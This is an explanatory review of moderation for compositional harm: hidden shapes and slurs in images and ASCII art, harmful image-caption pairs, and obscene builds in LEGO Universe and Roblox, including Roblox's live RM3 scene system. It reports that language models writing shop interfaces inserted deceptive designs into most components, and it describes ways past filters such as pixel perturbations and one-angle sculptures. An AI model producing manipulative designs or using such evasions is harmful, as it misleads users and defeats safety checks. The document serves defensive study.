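The first two methods falsely reported something in an ordinary photo more often than they correctly named a real hidden outline. This is close to a worst case, because the test used a prompt that described the picture as containing a hidden shape before allowing the answer "none", and a false report of a panda would do no harm in a filter for swastikas. Strongly hidden words are also far easier to detect, and using the three reduced copies recovered 92.3% of them. However, a filter that uses reduced copies is still likely to report hidden content in ordinary pictures of clouds and foliage.

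Template reconstruction did worse than the simple copies on pictures from a different ControlNet add-on, recognising only 4.8% of outlines. An attacker with access to the network could also cut its success on faint outlines from 43% to 9% by changing each pixel slightly.

Another method, by Chen and Soydaner, suits a service that already has a list of banned symbols. It makes seven versions of the picture, including a blurred one, one with stronger contrast and several that separate foreground from background. It transforms a library of known slurs and symbols in the same ways, then compares each version of the picture with the matching version of the library. A trained component sets the weight of each version. On Qu and colleagues' illusions, this gave a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that pass, so guessing scores 50%.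 Simple rules based on one fixed transformation reached at most about 60%, because they exposed harmless shapes along with hateful ones.

The false positive rate was 9.4% on illusions that contained digits. Ordinary photos might produce fewer false positives, but the test didn't include any. Chen and Soydaner also report that performance drops on families of symbols missing from the training data. Their figure of 98.2% on Li and colleagues' pictures counts a picture as solved if any one of seven answers is right, but a working filter would have to choose among the answers without knowing which is right. In Liu and colleagues' version of the seven-view test, at least one answer was right for 45.1% of outlines, but a vote among the seven picked the right one for only 19.4%.

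### Letters drawn with characters

People have long drawn pictures with keyboard characters (ASCII art), and the form flourished on the bulletin boards of the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose somebody draws a large letter T with hash signs. The top bar is one line of hash signs, and the stem is a single hash sign, indented with spaces, on each of the next six lines. A text filter receives the lines one after another, as a sequence of characters that doesn't resemble a T.

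*Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which language models solved 8% of reasoning tasks about such pictures and people solved 94%. It also cites a 2024 demonstration by Berezin and colleagues that models failed to detect toxic content drawn this way. The obvious fix is to render the text as an image in a fixed-width font and give the image to a VLM. *ASCIIEval* (2024) compares the raw text, the rendered image, and both together as inputs.

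An image filter can only check character pictures once they are rendered, but rendering may not be enough. In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 5,135 labelled character pictures and found that similarity between CLIP embeddings failed to separate most categories. A filter that uses CLIP to match pictures against a library, as Chen and Soydaner's does, would therefore need extra training for this material. Shrinking the rendered picture until the characters merge into strokes should help, for the same reason it helps with scenery.

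### A harmless caption on a harmless photo

The Hateful Memes Challenge, which Facebook launched in 2020, made combinations of image and text a standard research problem. In a typical example, the caption "look how many people love you" is an insult over a photo of an empty desert but not over a photo of a cheering crowd. The challenge included altered versions like this so that a model couldn't succeed by learning that certain words or photos were suspicious.

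Newer benchmarks keep this idea. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces one in which the harm comes only from the combination. It includes harmless counterparts and a written reason for each harmful pair, so a tester can check whether a model found the actual connection or was right by luck. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) requires the image and text in each unsafe case to be harmless on their own, and adds a separate set of cases to catch models that are too sensitive.

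A chatbot's answer can be harmful even when the image and text it responds to are each harmless. For example, a photo of two cleaning products and a question about whether mixing them would save time are each harmless, but a careless "yes" could poison somebody. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses two benchmarks that include such cases, SIUO and HoliSafe. HoliSafe also has cases where the image, the text or both are unsafe by themselves. Evaluators should report results separately for each type of case, since a model can get a good average by catching only the openly unsafe ones.

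There is reason to suspect that many do. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) swapped images and questions for ten VLMs and found that refusals depend mainly on the text. Five of the ten refused over 90% of harmful questions whatever the image. With a harmless question and a harmful image, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. The low figure isn't a failure in itself, since refusing a harmless question is often a mistake, but it means that a model's refusals are a poor substitute for a filter when the text looks innocent. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding a harmful image to a harmful question lowered the refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%.

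### Manipulative page layouts

A page for cancelling a subscription might have a large green button labelled "Keep my benefits" and a small grey link labelled "Cancel". Neither element is objectionable on its own, but their relative size and colour push people away from cancelling. Researchers call such layouts deceptive designs or dark patterns.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four language models to write 1,080 components for online shops, such as shopping carts and sign-up forms. They found at least one deceptive design in 603 of them (55.8%) and two or more in 330 (30.6%). These are the instances by type:

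| Type | What the design does | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Steers choices through appearance, or hides information | 671 |
| Forced action | Demands an extra step, such as registering, before the user can continue | 167 |
| Social engineering | Plays on social pressure or fear of loss | 149 |
| Sneaking | Leaves out or delays relevant facts | 37 |
| Obstruction | Makes an action needlessly hard to complete or undo | 37 |

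All 72 banners advertising deals had a deceptive design, compared with 5.6% of search panels. Deceptive designs were also more common when the request listed business goals such as maximising sales (68.3%) than when it stated no goals (52.5%).

The four raters had a background in interaction design. They began with 30 components and couldn't judge them reliably from appearance alone. A sign-up form, for example, is fine if the user asked for it but a nuisance if it covers the shopping cart and has no close button. Chen and colleagues therefore had the models also describe why each component looked as it did, what made it appear and what a user could do with it. Three raters then labelled each component, and a design counted if at least two of them agreed. Agreement was poor at first, but after they refined the definitions it averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

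How alarming the 55.8% is depends on the definition. It includes 226 instances of colour used to encourage an action, such as a red or green button, which many people would call ordinary marketing. Checking a component in isolation can also overcount or undercount problems. Chen and colleagues counted missing privacy information against a sign-up form, but the rest of a real page might supply it. They also saw no invented customer endorsements, which do appear when models write entire pages. In an earlier experiment by Krauß and colleagues, 20 people used ChatGPT to make shop pages, and every page had at least one dark pattern.

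Automated checks have the same difficulty with context. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) found that AI agents reliably detect patterns visible in one place, and do worst when the signs are spread over several steps or when something is missing. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) reports a recall of 88% and an AUROC of 0.93 for its detector, with about 7% false positives, mostly from legitimate pop-ups and cookie banners. The detector mainly missed patterns several clicks deep, which its crawler could not reach.

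When a layout spans several steps, a detector's score can depend heavily on whether detections are counted per step or per task. *DECEPTICON* (2025) reports both scores, and its per-task score requires only one correct detection anywhere in the task. The per-task score is the relevant one if a single alarm blocks the page, but false alarms should then also be counted per task.

### A checking procedure for flat content

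The evidence supports a four-step procedure for flat images and pages. A 3D object would also need views from several directions, and a live game would need screenshots taken during play.

1. **Render what the user will see.** Turn character art into an image in a fixed-width font, and open web pages at both desktop and phone widths. Click through the important paths, especially cancelling and going back, and save each state. Rendering flags nothing, but a wrong font or width can destroy a picture or produce one that no user would see.

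2. **View it at several scales.** Keep the original and add at least three reduced copies, from mild to strong, plus enlarged crops of any region that looks suspicious. This step probably adds the most false alarms. At the 9% that Liu and colleagues measured for ordinary photos, a million photos would produce 90,000 reports. A report should therefore lead to a second check for content that is actually banned. If that check wrongly confirmed one report in a hundred, 900 false alarms would remain.

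3. **Read the text in every view.** Pass it to the same text filter that handles captions. VLMs seem to complete unclear letters into familiar words: when Liu and colleagues replaced hidden words with anagrams of the same letters, accuracy fell by 23 to 35 percentage points, depending on the method. The same habit could turn random marks into a slur, so it is worth requiring that two neighbouring scales give the same reading.

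4. **Judge the image and the text together.** Ask what the combination communicates, or what the page leads a user to do, and require the model to name the elements responsible. The typical false alarm here is an invented connection, such as the harmful stories that the filter in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* sometimes read into innocent details. For pages it is the cookie banner. Testing each harmful pair alongside a version with the photo or the caption swapped shows how often this happens.

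## Game levels and 3D objects checked before publication

A player can view a 3D build from any angle, including angles that a filter's cameras miss. Checking before publication gives the filter time to examine it, because the build isn't changing and nobody else has seen it yet. These checks can't catch harmful arrangements that players make during play.

### LEGO Universe

LEGO Universe was an online game for children, who built models from virtual bricks and placed them on plots of land, called properties, that other players could visit. NetDevil, a studio in Colorado, developed it for the LEGO Group, and it ran from October 2010 to January 2012. Players could use only LEGO's own parts. These came in more than 2,000 types and 26 colours, according to *Building the Lego Universe Online*, an IEEE Spectrum article written before the launch. No single part was objectionable, so anything obscene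 that a player built was a compositional harm.

LEGO asks new employees to build a duck from six bricks. To test how few parts an obscene model needs, NetDevil had its team make the most obscene object they could from the same six bricks, in an exercise called Naughty Duck. Creative director Ryan Seabury told IEEE Spectrum that they produced a lot of phalluses. Players therefore received only a small pile of bricks at certain points in the game, which LEGO hoped would limit abuse to vaguely suggestive models.

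The main protection was human moderation, with each new build visible only to its maker until a moderator approved it. LEGO planned to have about 100 moderators on duty at any time, one for every 500 players. They would reject crosses and six-pointed stars as well as obscene shapes. LEGO also worried that players would build separate letters and line them up into profanities in various languages, and it considered banning letter shapes in public. GeekDad's *Lego Universe* (2010) mentioned approval waits of half an hour to a couple of hours. Friends could skip the wait if they first exchanged codes outside the game, according to Engadget's *Lego Universe's childhood innocence-preserving measures outlined*.

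Megan Fox, whom The Escapist identifies as a senior programmer on the game, described the system in tweets in May 2015. She said that a huge team received screenshots of every model and property. The developers also had orders to write software to detect penises automatically, which they found "utterly impossible at any scale". MCV's *Former Lego dev* quotes her three reasons: players hid the shapes from the filter's view, made them visible from only one angle, or spread them across several sculptures.

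The approval system is well documented because LEGO and NetDevil staff described it publicly in 2010. The account of the failed detector and why it failed relies on Fox's memory, more than three years after the game closed. LEGO had not responded to Splinter's request for comment for its article *LEGO Universe had a huge 'dong detection' problem, says former developer*. IEEE Spectrum reported that LEGO hoped to automate moderation eventually, which is consistent with Fox's account but does not confirm that anyone tried.

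Fox recalled that moderators were the largest running cost "or close to" it, according to SiliconANGLE's *How fear of penis towers held back progress on Lego Universe* (2015). The LEGO Group's *LEGO Universe*, a retrospective from 2021, lists the unexpectedly high cost of child safety among several reasons why the game failed. Some of that cost may reflect poor sales. A hundred moderators with 500 players each could cover 50,000 players online at once, but the game had only 30,000 to 40,000 subscribers in total in its first months.

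Fox also said that while the studio was testing the game, a child did come across a penis that an employee had built on his own in-game property. The build had presumably never been reviewed, and any exemption for trusted people, including the one for friends, leaves the same gap.

### What it takes to see the shape

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2010, so recognising an obscene shape in a clear picture is no longer "utterly impossible". But better recognition doesn't solve any of Fox's three problems, because in each the filter may never receive a picture that contains the shape.

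To find hidden shapes, a filter has to view the level from everywhere players can go. Many games already store a map of where characters can walk. The filter can pick points from this map, including points inside rooms and on rooftops, and render the scene at eye level from each. Cutting the level into horizontal slices, like floor plans, also exposes words laid out inside a sealed room, which matters if players can break down walls.

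To catch shapes made of several parts, the filter has to render the whole property. Otherwise, a player could get a column and two spheres approved separately, then push them together into an obscene shape. To prevent this, an approval should cover one exact version of a scene, and placing or moving an object should trigger a new check of the area around it.

### How many viewpoints are enough

The shape that is visible from one angle is a matter of geometry. As an illustration, suppose that a sculpture looks like a banned symbol only from within 15 degrees of one direction. All the directions from which a camera could look at the sculpture form a sphere, and the ones that reveal the symbol form a round patch on it. The patch covers

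(1 − cos 15°) / 2 ≈ 0.017

of the sphere, or 1.7%. A camera in a random direction therefore misses the symbol 98.3% of the time. If n cameras point in independent random directions, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.983ⁿ.

More views also mean more chances of a false alarm. The last column of the table assumes that each view of a harmless object has a 0.1% chance of setting one off, independently of the others:

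| Random views | Chance of finding the symbol | Harmless objects with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 58% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 82% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 97% | 18% |

The figures in the middle column hold only if the filter detects the symbol in every view that shows it, so a real filter would do worse. The figures in the last column are probably too pessimistic, because similar views of the same object tend to set off the same false alarms.

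Some random directions nearly coincide, so evenly spaced cameras are more efficient. Fewer than 100 of them can leave no direction more than 15 degrees from the nearest camera, which guarantees that at least one falls inside the patch. Players also can't look at most objects from underground, so the cameras can all be placed above the horizon. If the patch lies entirely above the horizon too, its share of the possible directions doubles to 3.4%, and the symbol appears in at least one of 50 random views 82% of the time.

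Silhouettes can also reduce the number of renders needed. From far away, an object's outline from behind is the mirror image of its outline from the front, so a filter that also tests mirror images can check both directions with one render. But a silhouette omits everything inside the outline, such as letters in coloured bricks on a wall, so it can't replace the ordinary picture.

A determined builder can make the angle narrower. A symbol visible only within 5 degrees of one viewing direction covers 0.19% of the sphere and has a 32% chance of appearing in at least one of 200 random views. Other players are also less likely to see such a symbol unless the builder tells them where to stand, so a sign, platform or bench that faces the sculpture is a good place for an extra camera.

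### Scanning a large level

In a flat level made of tiles, viewed from above or from the side, the viewing direction is known but the position isn't, so the filter has to slide a window across the level and test each position. The following numbers are also only an illustration.

In a level of 200 by 50 tiles, a 10-by-10 window that moves two tiles at a time has (200 − 10)/2 + 1 = 96 positions along the level and (50 − 10)/2 + 1 = 21 positions across it, or 96 × 21 = 2,016 in total. Testing each position in 8 orientations (four quarter turns and their mirror images) takes 16,128 tests.

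If the filter raises one false alarm per 10,000 tests, a harmless level produces about 1.6 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, 80% of harmless levels would have at least one. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the alarms would cluster and affect fewer levels, but the average would still be 1.6. To guarantee that at most 1% of harmless levels set off an alarm, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about one per 1.6 million tests.

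Small symbols take the most tests to find. Adding windows of 20 by 20 tiles at steps of four requires only 2,944 more tests, while adding windows of 5 by 5 at steps of one requires 72,128 more. The number of tests therefore depends largely on the smallest symbol worth finding, and a designer should choose that size deliberately. A swastika five tiles wide may matter if the tiles are large on the screen, but not if players never see them up close.

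The volume of new games makes false alarms a practical problem. In *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games*, Olson (2026) reports that users of Build, Roblox's tool for making games from plain-language requests, have published more than 70,000 games. If each contained one harmless level of this size, the filter would produce about 113,000 false alarms. People would need almost 1,900 hours to clear them at a minute each, so levels, like flat images, need a second automatic check.

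### Deciding what a view shows

A filter can compare each view with a library of known symbols. In a tile game, it can turn the view into a grid of filled and empty cells and count how many match the stored symbol. The false alarm rate has to be measured on real levels, because players build walls, corridors and windows rather than filling cells at random. If they did fill cells at random, a filter that allowed up to 5 wrong cells out of 100 would have a chance far below one in a billion billion of matching a given view. On real levels, the false alarm rate for simple symbols may be high however strict the match is, since a crossroads, for example, looks like a cross.

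A vision-language model can also recognise shapes that aren't in any library. A render is an ordinary picture, so the reduced copies and enlarged crops that help with optical illusions can help here too. In *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models to judge 3D objects. They tested six image-to-3D generators on pictures of knuckle dusters, firearm parts, realistic replica guns and similar items.

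For each object, two vision-language models received a collage of the original picture, a colour render and four normal maps showing the object from angles a quarter turn apart. A normal map colours each part of a surface by the direction it faces, so paint can't disguise the shape. The models then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the object kept the features that make the pictured item harmful.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores with those of five human raters on 240 objects. The rank correlations were moderate, mostly above 0.5 for one model and above 0.4 for the other. When the researchers weakened the harmful features in two steps, the average score fell from 4.68 to 4.37 and then to 3.19. The scores seem good enough for choosing which objects people should review first, but not for replacing human reviewers.

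The models also had an easier task than an upload filter would, because they received the original picture and the name of the object, neither of which a player has to supply. If a symbol is recognisable only within 15 degrees of one direction, four views will catch it for at most 6.8% of the directions it could face. Four views are enough for a knuckle duster, which is recognisable from most sides, but nearly useless against the sculptures that Fox described.

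Another option is to analyse the geometry directly, which needs no camera. Liu and colleagues trained several such filters on harmful objects and harmless ones, including lookalikes such as toy guns. The best filter overall classified more than 85% of objects correctly, but only 67.3% of the lookalikes. D2, a much simpler method from 2002 that uses only the distances between random pairs of points on the surface, classified 87.6% of the lookalikes correctly. However, a symbol visible only from one angle may be a scatter of blocks in three dimensions, so these filters would probably miss it.

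A filter with two thresholds can publish builds that score below the lower one, block those that score above the upper one, and keep the rest hidden until a person reviews them. The reviewer should see the view that caused the filter to flag the build, because a person who looks at only a few standard screenshots misses the same angles as an automatic filter with the same cameras. Nobody has published how many obscene builds LEGO's moderators missed.

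Roblox (2025) describes a similar division of labour. Automatic systems screen out almost all the violating content they detect before users see it, and people handle rare cases, complex investigations and appeals. To check that a policy is clear enough to enforce, Roblox has several people label the same examples and looks for agreement of at least 80%. Better camera views of an object won't help if reviewers disagree about whether what they see is obscene.

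### Objects and scenes made by AI

AI tools let people without building skills make whole levels. On 23 November 2026, Igromania's *Создавать игры в Roblox станет проще с ИИ-инструментами* reported that Roblox had begun beta testing Scene Generation, which creates a scene with models, textures and terrain from a description or a picture, usually in two to three minutes. Creators can also generate rooms, buildings and open areas separately and then join them. A banned symbol could be split between two areas that each pass a filter, so the filter also has to check the joined level.

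Roblox also lets players generate working objects, such as cars that drive. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox launches 4D generation creation feature enters beta* reports that the system splits an object into parts and assigns behaviours to them, and that players made more than 160,000 objects during early access. An object with moving parts can form a shape in motion that it doesn't have at rest, so a filter should also render it in the main positions it moves through.

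A service can check the request, the result or both. Checking the request takes little compute and stops openly harmful requests before anything is generated. But suppose a user asks for forty white cubes at coordinates that spell out a slur. The request contains no suspicious word, so a text filter would have to plot the coordinates to find the slur. A generator could also produce a banned symbol by accident, for example in the hedges of a garden maze, and checking the request would not catch it.

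Roblox checks game levels and 3D objects made with its own generation tools. Its *Experiences with Generative AI*, last updated in June 2026, states that all inputs and outputs go through moderation, including text filtering, image review and asset review. Users face no penalty if a harmless request leads to a result that breaks the rules. This seems right, since the user may not have intended the result, but the service still has to block it. Developers who connect an outside generator are responsible for its output.

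Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that checking the input can achieve little when the input is a picture. The two commercial generators flagged only three requests, or 0.28%. Four existing image filters had a recall between 0% and 27.3%, mainly because their developers had trained them to find things like nudity, which a product photo of a knuckle duster doesn't contain. A filter that the researchers trained for the purpose had a recall of 87.0% and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the harmless lookalikes.

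The input picture can also show less of the object than the generator produces, because the generator fills in whatever the picture leaves out. Objects generated from pictures taken from below matched the originals less well than those generated from pictures taken at an angle from above, but the average score for harmful features fell only from 3.65 to 3.35. A user could therefore submit an uninformative photo and still receive most of the dangerous shape.

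Liu and colleagues then combined several defences and tested them on ordinary, disguised and deliberately altered pictures. One defence was to retrain the generator to return a plain cube whenever it received a picture of a harmful item. These are the approximate results as they added each defence:

| Defences in place | Harmful shapes that remained | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the input picture | 30% | 4% |
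| Input filter and retrained generator | Under 5% | 11% |
| Input filter, retrained generator and filter on the finished object | Under 1% | 11% |

Without the retraining, the input and output filters together left about 6%. Retraining didn't work on two of the open-source generators, where it either changed nothing or broke harmless objects into fragments. Blocking one harmless request in nine would also be hard to accept in a game where children make things for fun.

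All these objects are harmful in themselves, so the percentages don't apply to harm that comes from arrangement. The same is true of the one earlier safety study of 3D generators that Liu and colleagues cite, which in 2025 gave text-to-3D models harmful prompts adapted from image generation. The checks probably have a different order of importance for arrangements, because a harmful arrangement can leave no trace in the request, which makes checking the result more important.

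In *3DEditSafe*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in software that edits a 3D scene from a written instruction. The software renders the scene from many viewpoints, has an image model edit each picture, and adjusts the scene until its renders match the edited pictures. The researchers added a safeguard that steers the image model away from gore and similar content. The safeguard wasn't always enough, because faint traces of such content left in separate pictures could reinforce one another when the software combined them into one scene.

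Their remedy is to check the scene itself while the software is adjusting it. For each rendered view, CLIP measures the similarity s between the view and the closest entry on a list of unsafe concepts. The software then adds the penalty

max(0, s − m)

to the quantity that it tries to minimise, where m is the similarity that it tolerates. A view below the margin costs nothing, and a view above it pushes the scene back towards something safer. Meng and colleagues report fewer unsafe views, but also visual flaws when the suppression is strong. Their benchmark has only 20 unsafe instructions and 10 harmless ones.

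The method also runs only if the instruction itself looks risky, so the list of coordinates that spells a slur would probably never trigger it. Checking every scene would solve that problem, but CLIP tends to miss large patterns made of harmless details. A filter for arrangements would need to replace CLIP with a recogniser that works on smaller copies of the renders or compares the renders with known symbols.

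## Live game scenes

A game can pass every check before publication and still fill up with banned symbols once people play it, because players bring their own avatars and many games let them build or draw. Roblox's *Policies & Procedures Governing Content Moderation* describes tools that evaluate a game whenever its developer publishes or updates it, and a human team that reviews the games these tools flag. Roblox also checks every wearable avatar item that anyone uploads. But in an interview for Deconstructor of Fun's *My Wife Deleted Roblox*, Eliza Jacobs, the company's vice president of safety product, said that Roblox has to look at approved items again once a developer combines them in a game, and then at how people play.

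In Roblox's example of the two layered shirts, one has "FU" on the torso and the other has "CK" on a sleeve. There are too many possible pairs to check in advance, but a service only needs to check the outfits that players put on.

Since January 2026, Roblox has scanned the complete avatar each time a player changes it. Before that, it relied on players to report bad outfits. Roblox gives the example of a black suit, an armband and a moustache, which are each allowed separately but together can make an avatar look like Adolf Hitler. If the scan finds a violation, the system removes everything the avatar is wearing and shows the player which policy the outfit broke. The player can object if the system made a mistake.

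This scan covers one avatar at a time, so it misses harm that depends on the surroundings. Roblox (2024) had already described such a case. A model trained only on 3D shapes would approve the avatar, and a model trained only on text would approve the words that went with it, but only a model trained on both would quickly detect the violation.

### Judging the whole scene

In early February 2026, Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* listed "real time multi-modal moderation" among the products due in the coming months. The system, which Roblox calls RM3, was running by late March. It is multimodal, meaning that its models evaluate several kinds of content together.

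Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, told Khaleej Times that RM3 starts by periodically capturing what players see on their screens (*How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?*, 2026). This makes choosing camera positions much easier. If a sculpture looks obscene from only one spot, a player who stands there supplies the right view, and if nobody stands there, nobody sees the obscene shape. The system can still miss the shape if it doesn't capture the screen while the player is looking at it.

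A family of AI models then assesses the avatars, text and 3D objects in the capture together. In *Roblox is changing online safety with AI* (Knutsson, 2026), Kaufman gave the example of a game with free drawing, where the system considers the drawing, the avatar and the setting as one scene. At that time, the rollout targeted problematic avatars and inappropriate drawings, which are themselves made of individually harmless brush strokes.

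RM3 also analyses how avatars move and interact to detect departures from normal play. Unusual behaviour is only a hint of harm, because players might just be holding a concert during a racing game. Kaufman didn't explain how the system weighs movement against the captured images.

If the system repeatedly finds violations in one server, meaning one running copy of a game with its own group of players, it closes that server. A large game can have thousands of servers at once. According to Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics* (2026), the picture blurs for the players, and a message explains the shutdown and lets them join another server or leave the game. At launch, only two kinds of violation, discrimination and romantic or sexual content, could close a server. The swear word on the two shirts is probably neither, so the avatar scan would have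 to catch it.

Waiting for repeated violations greatly reduces false alarms from random errors, but it is much less effective against systematic ones. Suppose the system checks one capture per server per minute and wrongly flags one harmless capture in 10,000. Over an hour, a harmless server has a 0.6% chance of at least one false flag. If the errors are independent, its chance of three or more is only about one in 29 million. In practice they won't be independent, since the models will probably flag a harmless mural again a minute after first flagging it.

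It also makes the system slower and more likely to catch lasting harm than brief harm. With one capture a minute, a gesture that lasts ten seconds has a one-in-six chance of appearing in a capture, and it can't appear in three unless the player repeats it. An offensive drawing on a wall will appear in every capture that shows the wall.

Roblox wants RM3 to cover all playtime. Players spent 35 billion hours on the platform in the last quarter of 2025, or about 380 million hours a day. One capture per player per minute would produce 23 billion captures a day, or about 264,000 a second. Roblox (2025) reported that its text filters handled more than 750,000 requests a second, but a picture usually takes far more computing than a line of chat. Players in the same server often see the same things, so the system could check only some players' views, but it would then sometimes skip the one player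 standing at the angle that reveals the harm.

### Shutdown counts and error rates

In March 2026, Roblox reported that RM3 had been closing about 5,000 servers a day. This figure doesn't measure how often the closures were correct.

In its announcement to game creators, Roblox also said it was shutting down "only 0.006% of daily server instances that violate our Community Standards". The percentage probably refers to all servers that run in a day, which would number about 83 million. That total is plausible, since it would mean about 4.6 hours of play per server, adding up all its players. Read literally, the wording would mean that about 83 million servers broke the rules every day and nearly all of them stayed open.

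On the second reading, the percentage limits the share of harmless servers closed by mistake. Even if every shutdown were a mistake, RM3 would have closed only about 0.006% of harmless servers. If the system watched only a tenth of all servers, that limit would rise to about 0.06% of the harmless servers it watched. The rate could also be much higher in games where players build and draw. One creator called the percentage meaningless because most servers run games without such features.

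A system can also make many wrong decisions despite a very low false positive rate. If half of the 5,000 shutdowns were mistakes, 2,500 groups of players would wrongly lose their game every day, yet the false positive rate across all servers would be about 0.003%.

The shutdown count doesn't measure recall. Assuming all 5,000 shutdowns were correct, recall would be 50% if 10,000 servers should have been shut down and 5% if 100,000 should have been.

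Roblox has better data than this. Before RM3 could close any servers, the company ran it in what it calls "shadow mode", in which the system only flagged servers and human reviewers decided whether the flags were justified. A trial like this is worth copying because it shows designers how the filter behaves on real traffic without closing any player's server. According to Kaufman, the evaluation covers both wrong flags and missed violations, and draws on screenshots and abuse reports.

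Reviewing flagged servers gives the share of flags that are wrong. This differs from the share of harmless servers that the filter flags, though both are sometimes called the false positive rate. To find missed violations, reviewers must check servers that the filter passed. Abuse reports can direct them to some of these, but only where a player noticed the problem and reported it.

Human reviewers still assess the system every day to determine its false positive rate, and Roblox says it aims for shutdowns to happen only when that rate is low. Roblox has not given the rate or defined "low" in its announcements of RM3. By contrast, it published a recall of 98% in English for a text filter that detects personal information in chat. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) also examines chat. There seems to be no comparable evaluation of the scene system, so outsiders can't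 tell whether it works well.

### What to shut down or remove

Once a filter has found a harmful scene, the service has to decide what to act on. Narrower actions spare innocent players, but they require the service to know more about where the harm came from:

| Action | What the service must identify | Effect on innocent players |
|---|---|---|
| Reset an avatar | The avatar with the offending outfit | None |
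| Remove objects or drawings | The pieces that form the harmful arrangement | They may lose part of a shared build |
| Remove a player | The person responsible | None, if the service picks the right person |
| Close one server | The server | Everyone in it has to move |
| Take down the game | The game | Nobody can play it |

Roblox's earlier moderation could affect a whole game even when only a small part of it was a problem. Closing a single server is a clear improvement, but it still interrupts everyone on it, and the shutdown itself does not stop the offender from joining another.

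Creators who replied to the announcement mostly worried about sabotage. One pointed out that in a game with free building, somebody could load an offensive base, wait for the shutdown, join a new server and do it again until hundreds of servers had closed. This wouldn't require hacking. The developer of a game about designing avatars said the team couldn't possibly moderate every player's outfit. Roblox answered that it looks daily for games with unusually frequent shutdowns and has people review them. It also planned to shift from closing servers to penalising individual players.

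These replies are predictions creators made when they first heard of the system, and they don't document any wrongful server shutdowns. The evidence of mistakes in pre-publication checks is firmer. In a thread called *Publishing AND Saving in Roblox Studio Automatically Moderates Place (& Assets)*, several creators reported that Roblox took down their games, including a private test version, as soon as they published them, and that it later reinstated at least one. Those checks are a separate system, so these reports aren't evidence about RM3.

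The responsible player is easy to identify when the problem is an outfit or a chat message, and Roblox acts directly against that player. Responsibility is harder to assign when players build something together. Suppose three players each add letters to a wall and the result is a slur. The player who placed the last letter may have planned it or may have been writing a name, so removing the letters is safer than banning that player. A record of who placed each piece, and when, would help a reviewer decide on penalties later.

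Developers can already remove or ban players from their own games. Roblox also planned a function, expected in the second quarter of 2026, that would warn a game before its server closed, and several creators asked why Roblox hadn't waited for it before starting the shutdowns. Creators also asked for a way to send a player's creation to Roblox's models during play, so that the game could remove it before the whole server was affected. This seems the best of the suggestions, since the game often knows who built what. The main risk is that an attacker could use the function to test variations until one passes, so the service would need to limit how often a player's creations can be resubmitted.

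### Reports from players

Players also find violations that the automatic systems miss, but a report is useful only if it identifies the right object. Roblox's old reporting tool relied mainly on chat logs and included no pictures. When the company began testing screenshots, it found that it couldn't always tell which avatar belonged to which player when avatars overlapped.

When a player opens a report, the system lists everyone in the session and leaves out those who aren't in view. It then uses ray casting to work out a box around each remaining avatar, and saves a screenshot at the same moment. Ray casting sends an imaginary line through the 3D scene and finds what it hits. The boxes link each avatar in the screenshot to a known account. Finding them takes 3.5 milliseconds on average. A game that draws 60 frames a second has almost 17 milliseconds for each, so the player shouldn't notice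 a pause.

The player can then mark the offender in what Roblox calls Highlight Mode. In the first version, a click sent out rays in a circle around the cursor, and the system recorded the avatar they hit. Roblox found in its own research that children aged 9 to 13 could complete reports more easily this way. But the method worked only for avatars. A circle of rays can't reliably pick out one flower in a garden with dozens of overlapping plants.

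The current version copies part of the scene instead. Roblox's engine keeps a description of every object in a game, which can take up gigabytes, so the system clones only the key objects needed to draw the scene. The player enters this copy and marks the exact object. The report then contains the object's data as well as a screenshot. For compositional harm, such as a slur built from ordinary blocks, a moderator needs the screenshot to see the slur and the data to identify which blocks to remove.

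Roblox chose to record this evidence on the player's device rather than on the game server, because the server's copy may not match what the player saw. A game can run scripts that change the scene on one device only, and some physical effects play out differently on each machine. But someone who tampers with the program on their own device could forge evidence against another player.

Roblox says that it checks reports against other signals, and compares this to the way weather forecasters can cope with a few faulty stations. The comparison works best in a busy server, where other players' devices can confirm what was there. It works less well if a group of players coordinates false reports, or if only two people were present. For a serious penalty, a service should probably require evidence that the reporter couldn't have forged, such as the server's own record of what the accused player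 was wearing.

In March 2026, reports through this system led to the automatic removal of more than 19,000 avatars. *Roblox Eleva a Segurança com IA 'Observadora' e Moderação Espacial em 3D* (Rezende, 2026) wrongly gives this monthly total as a daily figure, which overstates the rate by a factor of about 30. About 19% of eligible reports included a visual annotation.

The scan of complete avatars had been running since January, so many of these 19,000 were probably outfits it had passed. The reports are therefore one of the few public signs of what the scan misses. They can't be used to calculate its recall, because nobody has published how many bad outfits it caught, and some of the removals may have been mistakes.

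Roblox's *Major Updates to In-Game Reporting Tools* (2026) describes report questions that adapt to the type of problem. The player's answers determine which team receives the report and what evidence comes with it. Roblox also uses reports to train its automatic systems on new slang and new ways around its rules. When Roblox acts on a report, it can notify the player who submitted it about 99% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many reports led to action or how many decisions were correct.

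### Harm that a snapshot misses

A single picture of an avatar with one arm raised could show a wave or a Nazi salute. It may be possible to tell them apart only by seeing whether the arm moves and whether the avatar is marching. Roblox acknowledges that a snapshot isn't enough to judge such cases, and gives the example of emotes (preset gestures and dances) combined with player movement. An avatar could also trace a banned symbol by walking, and no single picture would show the symbol.

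Reports can also miss a gesture, because the system takes the screenshot when the player opens the report, and the gesture may be over by then. To catch it, the system has to record continuously and keep the last few seconds.

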